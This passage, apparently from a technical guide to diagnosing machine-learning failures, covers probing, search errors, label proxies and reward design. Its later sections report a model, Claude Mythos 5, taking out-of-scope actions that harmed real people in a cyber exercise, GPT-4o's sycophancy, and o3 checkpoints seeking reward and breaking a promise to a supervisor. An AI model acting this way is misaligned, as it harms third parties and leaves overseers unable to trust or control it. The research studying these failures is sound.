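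By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. But any probe makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence. Let q be the share of errors in which the probe detects nothing, and q₀ the share in which it would detect nothing if the evidence were truly absent. The errors without evidence alone contribute q₀(1 − μ) to q, so

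q ≥ q₀(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − q/q₀

In the clinic, the probe detected nothing in 10 of the 40 missed melanomas, so q is 0.25. If it detects nothing in 90% of harmless moles, and we use that figure for q₀, then μ is at least 1 − 0.25/0.9, or 72%. At least 29 of the 40 errors would then be failures to use the information. A probe with the same q that flagged half of all harmless moles as malignant would give a lower bound of only 50%.

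Nobody can observe q₀ directly for the vision-language models, so the researchers estimated it by adding noise to the object until its image was visibly degraded but still recognisable, then counting how often the probe detected nothing. They obtained lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The LLaVA figure implies a q₀ of about 69%.

The bound holds only if the probe detects nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when the object is noisy, which may not be the case. Suppose a model encodes that an object is a table but not what the table is made of. The probe might still pick "wood", because tables are often wooden. Noise removes this clue by hiding the table as well as its material, so testing with noise would overstate how often the probe detects nothing when the evidence is absent. The true q₀ would then be lower, and so would the bound. The conclusion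 that most errors are failures of use could still hold after a moderate correction, more easily for LLaVA than for Qwen.

#### Counting repeated actions

*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) studies video models that describe exercises fluently but miscount the repetitions. It uses 32,233 clips cut from 1,038 exercise videos, each containing an exact number of repetitions from 1 to 20, and another 10,000 artificial clips. On real clips with 14 or more repetitions, a program built for counting came within one of the correct count 66% of the time, while the best of seven general video models did so 22% of the time.

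The researchers trained a linear probe on 1,000 clips, using the final activations from which the model produces the first token of its answer. They then tested the probe on clips from other videos, with the same number of clips for each count.

| Model | Average error of the answer | Average error of the probe | Answer, 14–20 repetitions | Probe, 14–20 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.91 | 2.49 | 6.35 | 2.75 |
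| Qwen3-VL | 7.88 | 3.05 | 13.43 | 3.54 |

Always answering "10" would give an average error of 5.0 on this test. Both probes clearly do better, so the activations contain information about the count. Qwen3-VL's answers do worse than the constant, so part of its probe's advantage comes from learning the range and spread of the counts from the training labels, which nobody gave the model. For 7 to 13 repetitions, the Cosmos probe came within one of the right number no more often than the model's answers did (39.7% against 40.7%).

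The artificial clips seem to provide stronger evidence. Each lasts four seconds and shows one simple change, such as a flashing disc, so neither the length of the clip nor the scenery reveals the count. The probes came within one of the correct count over 91% of the time, while the models' answers did so only 16% to 18% of the time. However, the models received only 16 frames per clip. Following a disc as it flashes on and off takes at least two frames per flash, so 16 frames can show at most eight flashes. For higher counts, the probes probably use some other information about the count, such as the pattern of bright and dark frames that each count happens to produce, so their accuracy there isn't evidence that the model followed the repetitions.

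The results for Cosmos on real videos are more convincing, because that model typically received 57 frames per clip. Clip length alone predicted the count with an average relative error of 57%, compared with 30% for the probe.

### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Outsiders cannot probe models such as GPT-5 because they have no access to the activations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses only the models' answers to draw a similar distinction, between storing a fact and recalling it. It found that leading models had stored nearly all of the tested facts but often failed to recall them, though this result depends on how it defines storage and recall.

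The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each fact, with eight attempts per question. One fact might be that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually produced the answer when given the original passage up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question that replaced it. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four questions right without the passage. Two questions asked for the club and two for the band, in different wordings.

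When a model has not stored a fact, the remedy is more training data or a larger model. The researchers recommend changing later training, or letting the model reason before it answers, when it has stored a fact but cannot recall it. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were neither stored nor answerable from 85% to 23%. The share that were stored but not recalled did not fall in the same way, and peaked at 40% when the models answered directly.

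The clearest evidence of a recall problem comes from comparisons that use the same definitions on both sides. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited, a difference of five points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited, a difference of 21 points. Most models were also worse at producing the answer when the question reversed the passage's order, but they could pick it from a list at least about as well, so they had evidently learned some link in that direction.

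The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the four, independently, it would fail at least one for 34% of facts. The original passage may also have helped the models work out facts they had not stored, though the researchers chose answers that were hard to guess and turned off reasoning for this test.

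When models built for reasoning used it, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. This supports the distinction between stored and missing facts, because labels based on one set of questions predicted which failures a different intervention, reasoning, would fix. Whether a model should have admitted that it could not recall a fact is a separate question, which depends on whether its training rewarded guessing.

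### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples may learn the task itself instead of revealing information the model already encodes. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. The investigator trains the probe on the same inputs with arbitrary labels, for example by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random category. A probe that learns these labels well has enough capacity to memorise, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is more informative.

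Khoshnoodi and Bargal ran a similar check by shuffling the counts in the training clips. The probe trained on the shuffled counts had an average error of 6.57, about what random guessing would give. The original probe's flexibility therefore doesn't fully explain its results.

A probe may have learned a real pattern that the model had no reason to follow, and testing with shuffled labels cannot rule this out. Veikherman and colleagues reduced many descriptions to a few standard ones, so that "octagonal" counted as triangular and "off white" as grey. A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" would be wrong by this convention. A probe trained on these labels can learn to score the sign as "triangular", and the case then counts as information that the model encoded but failed to use, when the fault is actually in the labels. A team can estimate how often this happens by having people read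 a sample of the errors.

### What a linear probe cannot settle

Even an untrained network can pass a probing test. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depended on two hidden quantities and fed these inputs to networks with random parameters. Once a network had about 100 activations, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. This happens because, with enough random activations, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function of the inputs.

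A team can test whether training contributed anything by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. Success on the untrained copy shows only that the input contained the information. If a probe on an untrained skin classifier detects the missed melanomas as well as a probe on the trained one, the photographs contain the necessary detail, but the trained network may never have learned to pick it out.

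Kutluozen and colleagues also propose predicting the activations from the quantity, to see how much of their variation it explains. A score of 1 means it explains all of the variation, and a low score means the quantity is a minor part of what the network represents. In their simulation, the random network scored about 0.2. Two trained networks scored 0.78 and 0.99, although ordinary probes were perfect on both. They also recommend checking whether the quantity lines up with the strongest patterns in the activations, and whether a probe still works on a different kind of input. When they applied their tests to six pretrained vision models, the results fell between the random networks and the ideal case.

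These tests matter most for claims about how a model organises its information. A repair may still work when a quantity explains little of the variation, as long as the later layers can learn to use it.

A failed linear probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each either +1 or −1, and a mole is malignant exactly when they match. The product a × b always gives the right answer. But if all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of a and b gets more than three of the four right. Before concluding that the information is absent, a team should probe several layers and try a slightly more flexible probe, with a control task to guard against memorising. Even if every probe fails, the architecture may still be capable of the task.

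### Decodable does not mean used

A probe may pick up information that plays no part in the model's answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested five language models on multi-step arithmetic problems in which one earlier result had been replaced with a wrong number. In all five models, a linear probe could tell the altered problems from the clean ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The same probe was close to guessing at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer.

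Investigators should run the probe on cases the model got right as well as on its errors. If the probe detects evidence of an error equally often in both, the presence of that evidence doesn't explain why the model recovers in some cases and gives a wrong answer in others.

A better test changes the activations and watches the answer. To remove the direction that a probe reads, an investigator can replace h with

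h − (w·h / w·w) w

which makes the weighted sum w·h exactly zero and leaves every direction at right angles to w untouched. If the model's answers stay the same, it was probably not using that direction, although it may have a copy of the same information elsewhere. If they change, the direction matters, though perhaps for more than one reason.

Strengthening the connection is more useful for repairs. Veikherman and colleagues increased the weight that the language model gave to the part of the picture showing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had detected the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, because the probe predicted which errors the change was more likely to fix. But about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, so either the change was too crude or the probe overestimated how often the model had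 usable evidence. The change also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong, and it requires someone to mark the object first. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) avoids the need for marking by using the model's own attention to find the relevant region, and reports better accuracy for several model families without retraining.

Some interventions supply the information again, which makes them harder to interpret. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models two named values separated by filler text and asked for the first. On the questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong with 256 tokens of filler, a probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right after the researchers repeated the right value closer to the question.

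The repair would have worked just as well if the model had lost the value completely, since the prompt now contained a fresh copy nearby. Only the probe is evidence that the model still held the value. A team that just wants correct answers can use the repair without knowing whether the value was lost.

### Misplaced thresholds

Much of the information that probes recover is also in the model's output scores, so anyone who can see those scores can find it without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time and got exactly 50% right, because half of the conclusions did follow. A linear probe reached 90% on unfamiliar forms of argument.

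Villuri and colleagues then looked at the scores behind the answers. The model answers "yes" when this margin is positive:

margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

Valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones, but all the margins were positive. If the margin averaged 9 for valid conclusions and 7 for invalid ones, for example, a cutoff of 8 would separate many of them, while the model's cutoff of 0 would label them all valid. Changing the cutoff raised the real model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, which closed 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 82%.

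In a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, the probe ranked the conclusions barely better than the margin did. When the model wrote its own answer, it was right 85% of the time, but 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". Taking the answer from the margin instead, with a fitted cutoff, raised accuracy to 94%.

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) describes a similar problem with three possible answers. In one test on logic puzzles with unfamiliar words, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 puzzles. The researchers added one constant to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false", chosen so that the model would pick the three answers equally often on a separate set of puzzles. In one puzzle whose right answer was "true", "unknown" originally had the highest score, at −3.49, and "true" had −5.89. Adding 3.25 to the score for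 "true" raised it to −2.64, the highest of the three, while "false" remained last at −4.63 after its constant of 1.55 was added.

Accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. The method needs no correct answers, but it requires knowing how common each answer should be, which may not be known for a deployed system. Two constants could not have supplied the logic, so the model's scores must already have contained useful information about individual puzzles. A probe reached 83% on the same puzzles, so the constants closed only about half of the gap between the model's original accuracy and the probe's. Probes trained on random labels stayed near 33%, so memorisation by the probe is unlikely to explain the rest.

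A team should therefore look at the model's output scores before it trains a probe. It should treat information as hidden only if the probe recovers it and the scores do not already show it.

| Output scores separate right from wrong | Probe separates right from wrong | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Misplaced threshold or a faulty answer format | Adjust the cutoff or the prompt |
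| No | Yes | Later layers do not pass the information on | Intervene on the activations or retrain the later layers |
| No | No | Information absent, or in a form the probe can't read | Check the input, then try other layers and probes |

A second experiment by Villuri and colleagues produced the other two patterns. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. For long paths, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to guessing, so there was little sign of hidden information. For short paths, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The model had some information that its output scores did not reflect, but much less than it would need to know the answer.

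Villuri and colleagues also found that a simple measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion scored 0.76 on the logic task, compared with 0.96 for the probe. When models wrote free-form answers instead of "yes" or "no", ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. A probe should beat such a baseline before anyone treats its success as evidence about the model's internals.

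The miscounted exercises may also be partly a threshold problem. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the scores for the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen". To test this, a team could take each word's score on a video, subtract that word's average score over many videos, and check whether the correct count then scores highest.

### Retraining only the last layer

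A classifier's last layer computes weighted sums of the activations just before it, as a linear probe on those activations would. Replacing that layer with a newly trained one therefore uses a probe to repair the model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) and found that it matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard tests.

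The Waterbirds pictures illustrate the steps:

1. Train the whole network as usual. It learns to rely partly on the background, so it often mistakes land birds on water for waterbirds.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Collect a small set of pictures in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Retrain the last layer on that set, and test it on new pictures from each combination of bird and background.

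If accuracy on land birds over water recovers, the earlier layers already represented the birds, and the old last layer gave too much weight to the background. This is stronger evidence than a separate probe provides, because the rest of the original network now produces correct classifications with a new last layer. The recovery doesn't show that the old model used those bird features.

If accuracy does not recover, the features may be missing, or they may be present in a form that the last layer's weighted sum cannot separate. The balanced set may also be too small, since a last layer with thousands of inputs can memorise a few hundred pictures. Testing on new pictures reveals memorisation, and retraining on balanced sets of several sizes shows whether more examples would help.

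Even if the repair succeeds, missing data may still have caused the fault. Retraining the last layer requires pictures of land birds on water, and the network might never have developed the fault if its original training data had included enough of them. But a successful repair does show that the team needs only enough pictures to retrain one layer, rather than enough to teach the whole network what a bird looks like. As a control, the team can retrain the last layer on the same number of pictures with the original mix of backgrounds. If that works equally well, balancing the data did not cause the improvement.

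The skin classifier's training data may have the wrong labels as well as the wrong mix of patients, so the team needs one more comparison. They can retrain the last layer twice on the same balanced photographs, once with the old "biopsied" labels and once with pathology results. If only the pathology results help, the earlier layers already distinguish melanomas on dark skin, and the last layer failed to use that information because it was trained on the old labels.

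## Testing whether the objective was wrong

Retraining the skin classifier's last layer on two sets of labels tests the objective by trying a better one. Investigators can often test the objective without retraining, by comparing the scores it would have given the wrong and right outputs. If the wrong output scores at least as well as the right one, better training on the same objective would not have prevented the failure.

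### The scoring test

Suppose the skin classifier gives a melanoma on dark skin a 10% chance of being malignant when it should have given 90%. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. If the doctor never biopsied the mole, the recorded label is "benign". The wrong output then has a loss of −ln(0.9), or 0.11, and the right output has a loss of −ln(0.1), or 2.30, so the objective favours the wrong output. If the label came from a pathology report, it would be "malignant" and the two losses would swap. One such case could be a clerical error, so the team should repeat the calculation over many failures.

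Some systems, such as translation programs and route planners, search through many possible outputs and pick the one with the best score. They need an extra check because the search may miss the output that the model scores highest. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, calls this a search error. It uses the term "model error" for cases where the model gives a worse output a higher score than a better one.

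| Model's own score favours | Training objective favours | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| The right output | Either | Search |
| The wrong output | The right output | Learning: a data gap, a representational limit or poor optimisation |
| The wrong output | The wrong output, or neither | Objective |

If Waymo described its priority rule correctly, the rule made the software rank the wrong action highest, so a better search would not have kept the cars in place.

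### An empty translation with the best score

A translation model writes one token at a time, and a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Programs usually search for a probable translation with beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a slower search that always finds the most probable translation. Because every added token lowers the product, the search can drop a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far.

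The comparison of the methods used 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | Missed the top-scoring translation | Returned nothing | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

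For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. The ordinary program worked only because its search kept missing that output. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) had argued that if search errors were common, a better search algorithm would be a promising repair. Here search errors were common, and removing them ruined the translations. An investigator therefore has to check which output scores highest, as well as count how often the search misses it.

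An empty translation can score higher than a good one because the model multiplies the probabilities of a translation's tokens. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, its score is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation needs only the marker that ends a sentence, so it scores higher if the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start. In the experiment, the empty translation scored highest for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

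Length explains only part of the problem. The researchers tried a common remedy, dividing each translation's score by its length, on a subset of sentences. Exact search then produced translations of about the right length, but its BLEU score was 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search.

The experiment used the trained model's own scores, so it does not show that the training objective was wrong. The training loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the human translation. Unless the human translation is empty, moving probability from the empty translation to the human one would lower the loss, which suggests a learning failure. But Stahlberg and Byrne cite some researchers who blame the objective, arguing that it underestimates the gap between correct and shorter translations when data are limited, and others who blame noisy training data.

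The model may also have learned exactly what its objective specifies. If 1% of training sentences had blank translations by mistake, and the good translations of a sentence were spread over thousands of wordings, each with a probability below 1%, a perfect model of the data would rank the blank first. The fix would be to clean the data or to stop choosing the single most probable output. Training the same model on cleaned data would show how much the noise contributes to the failure.

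### Health costs as a proxy for illness

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to one widely used algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, and to the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and the algorithm referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

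At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also indicated that Black patients were sicker. The algorithm did not receive race as an input.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the scores with two outcomes, cost and illness. The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did this well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. If the problem had been too few Black patients in the training data, the cost predictions for them would probably have been less reliable. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year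 than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to care and differences in how doctors treat them.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, on the same patients and inputs, and changed only the label.

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
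|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The experiment scores whole models on both cost and illness. The model trained on cost is the best of the three on cost and the worst on illness. The experiment also counts against the other explanations, because the inputs contained enough information to find sicker patients, and the same type of model could use it once the label changed.

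The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and cost, without changing the sample, inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

That figure comes from stored records, not from patients who received different care. The number of active conditions is also a proxy. People who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses, so the true disparity may be larger than the measured one. A better label may not remove all of the disparity. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the group above that threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the simulation used known illnesses,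 which a real model would have to predict.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that ordinary validation would have approved cost as a reliable and well-measured label. The scoring test needs a measure of the real goal that is independent of the label, but the sample can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that needed 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to compare candidate labels.

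### The agreeable GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this mainly to the reward.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate each reply and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

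A made-up example shows how changing the reward weights can reverse a preference. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for 20% of the reward, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The order reverses when their weight passes one third, even though neither signal has changed.

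OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. It had no deployment test for sycophancy and did not ask its hands-on testers to look for it, though some reported that the model felt slightly off. It also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare their reactions with those of users on the old model. The small group seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI launched the update. But both the A/B tests and the new reward included thumbs ratings, so flattery could look like an improvement on that measure.

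Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its core training techniques.

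The rollback removed every change at once, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. OpenAI's account reports no training run that left out only the thumbs signal, so its explanation is plausible but untested in public. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, so removing them one at a time might miss a combined effect. A first check that needs less compute would be to score pairs of honest and flattering replies under the old and new reward weights. If the flattering replies score higher only under the new weights, the reward is at fault whatever the other changes did.

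### False answers and the reward for guessing

Chatbots also give confident false answers, such as a wrong birthday for a real person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) analyses these errors mathematically and finds sources matching all three main causes.

**Rare facts.** A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that states it, and getting it wrong reflects a data gap. Kalai and colleagues prove that after the first stage of training, the model's error rate on such facts is at least approximately the share of them that appear just once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

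Some models cannot express the right rule. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't make "his" or "her" agree with a name further back in the sentence.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 25% sure of its answers earns 25 points per 100 questions by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If developers train or select models for such scores, they reward guessing, so the objective is misspecified.

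In the scoring test, the investigator has to compare policies over many questions, because a wrong guess and "I don't know" both score zero on any one question. A policy of guessing scores higher overall because some guesses are correct.

The best policy depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating such a threshold in the benchmark's instructions.

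When a model gives a wrong birthday, missing data and the scoring rule can both be causes, since another document might have supplied the date and another scoring rule might have produced "I don't know". To test whether the scoring rule contributed, a team could state a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and ask the same questions again. If many wrong answers become "I don't know" while most right answers stay the same, the model had a usable estimate of its own uncertainty but was not acting on it. The model may also have stored the date but failed to recall it, and letting it reason before answering would help reveal this.

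Kalai and colleagues also show that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. An older version of the theory defines errors more narrowly. It counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the source of the training documents (*Innovation*, 2026). By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Results based on this definition cannot be used to detect errors in the source, so we can learn little about bad labels from them.

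### CoinRun: the right reward and too few kinds of level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels that all had the coin at the far end, giving them 10 points for reaching it and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

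When the scoring test uses the new levels, it shows that the developers did not reward the wrong goal, although the agents' behaviour made it look that way. On those levels, collecting the coin earns 10 points and running past it earns nothing, so the reward favours the right behaviour. On the training levels, both behaviours earn 10 points, so an investigator who scored only those levels would find a tie and might wrongly blame the reward. The scores should therefore come from cases where the two behaviours differ, and from the deployment distribution if possible.

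The retraining results support the explanation that data was missing. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ignored it. Even a small change can be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. Doubling the reward for a coin that is always at the end would change nothing, because going to the coin and going to the end would both earn twice as much.

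*CoinRun* (2023) reports a correction that used no new reward information. The agent first learned on the standard levels. It then continued learning on levels with the coin in other places, without being told when it had succeeded, and went on to pursue the coin. This is further evidence that the original reward was adequate, although the researchers also changed the learning algorithm, which may explain part of the result.

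### Not knowing and not acting on knowledge

An agent may do something harmful because it lacks a relevant fact, or because it has the fact and acts anyway. More information might fix the first problem but not the second. One way to tell them apart is to replay the situation, ask the model about it directly, and compare its answers with what it does when it is free to act.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method after a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, which it had run 43 times with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs, the model took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in a simulation and recorded the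 model's actions and reasoning. They separately asked it questions about the exercise's scope.

The model often took the prohibited actions even in situations where its answers to direct questions described them as harmful to real people. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for many of the failures. But a question can bring up a consideration that the model would not have reached by itself. An investigator could check for this by stating in the instructions that the actions would harm real people and seeing whether the model takes them less often.

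The model may also have reached a different conclusion during the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people were part of the simulation. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. That seems right for deciding whether to trust the model. But what to repair depends on whether the model misjudged the situation or found an excuse, and its written reasoning may not show which.

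The problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers, so the cause is probably not specific to one company's training.

The original rate of nine in 43 is about 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. An investigator would need nearly 200 replays in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves the rate. Even a precise rate would not identify the fault in training. Developers may have rewarded finishing the task and ignored how the model did it, or the training may have included too few cases where an action reached beyond the exercise.

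### Whether a model follows the grader or the user

Answers to direct questions are also weak evidence if a model has learned to say whatever earns reward. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the outputs. A model that does what its users want and a model that does what the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to separate them by changing what the model has learned about the grader:

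1. Generate about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers code with single quotation marks. Generate a similar number in which users prefer double ones.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on both sets.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses single quotation marks.

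The measure is

gap = (rate when the grader prefers single and users prefer double) − (rate when the grader prefers double and users prefer single)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds so that changes remain visible even in habits that are already very common or very rare. They put the preferences in training documents because a model might treat a statement in the prompt as false or as a test. They also had to give the two parties opposing preferences, because when an earlier version described only one party's preference, models inferred that the party they normally followed shared that preference.

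To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, because the original model already favoured the grader and further training was shrinking the gap. This is plausible, but the comparison between users and the grader matters most, so a small gap in a new model is hard to interpret. Changes between versions of one model are more credible.

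The main experiment compared four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, though the increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better.

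They then tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, and the other reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
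|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 at the late checkpoint, where the two rates were 9% and 87%. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

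Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also sided with the grader more. In one comparison of coding style, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for another open model, Kimi K2.5.

Reward-seeking may be harder to repair than the CoinRun failure. In CoinRun, researchers could move the coin away from the end of the level so that the reward favoured the right behaviour. No choice of training examples can separate the grader's judgement from the reward in this way, because that judgement is the reward. Correcting the grader's mistakes removes the incentive to follow them, but when the grader is already right, a purely reward-seeking model gets the same score as one that does what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that more varied training alone will not be enough.

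## How often investigators get the cause right

Højmark and colleagues could check their method because they had trained some models to please a known party. Investigators of real failures rarely learn whether their diagnosis was right, so the best evidence of how often they succeed comes from experiments where researchers plant a fault and test whether a method, a person or an AI system can find it.

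### Planted faults in image classifiers

Developers often examine an image classifier with a feature attribution, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to its output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked which faults these maps can reveal. They planted four:

- They put every bird in the training photographs against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest.
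- They gave 10% of the training photographs the wrong label.
- They reset layers of a trained network to random values.
- They gave models pictures of a kind absent from the training data.

The maps clearly revealed only the misleading backgrounds. To test for wrong labels, the researchers compared maps of the same photograph from two models, one trained on the right label and the other on the wrong one. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical, so the maps gave little sign of a bad label. Some methods produced nearly the same map even after the researchers reset the network's upper layers. A team that relies on heat maps might therefore find a spurious feature but miss faulty labels, a common source of misspecified objectives.

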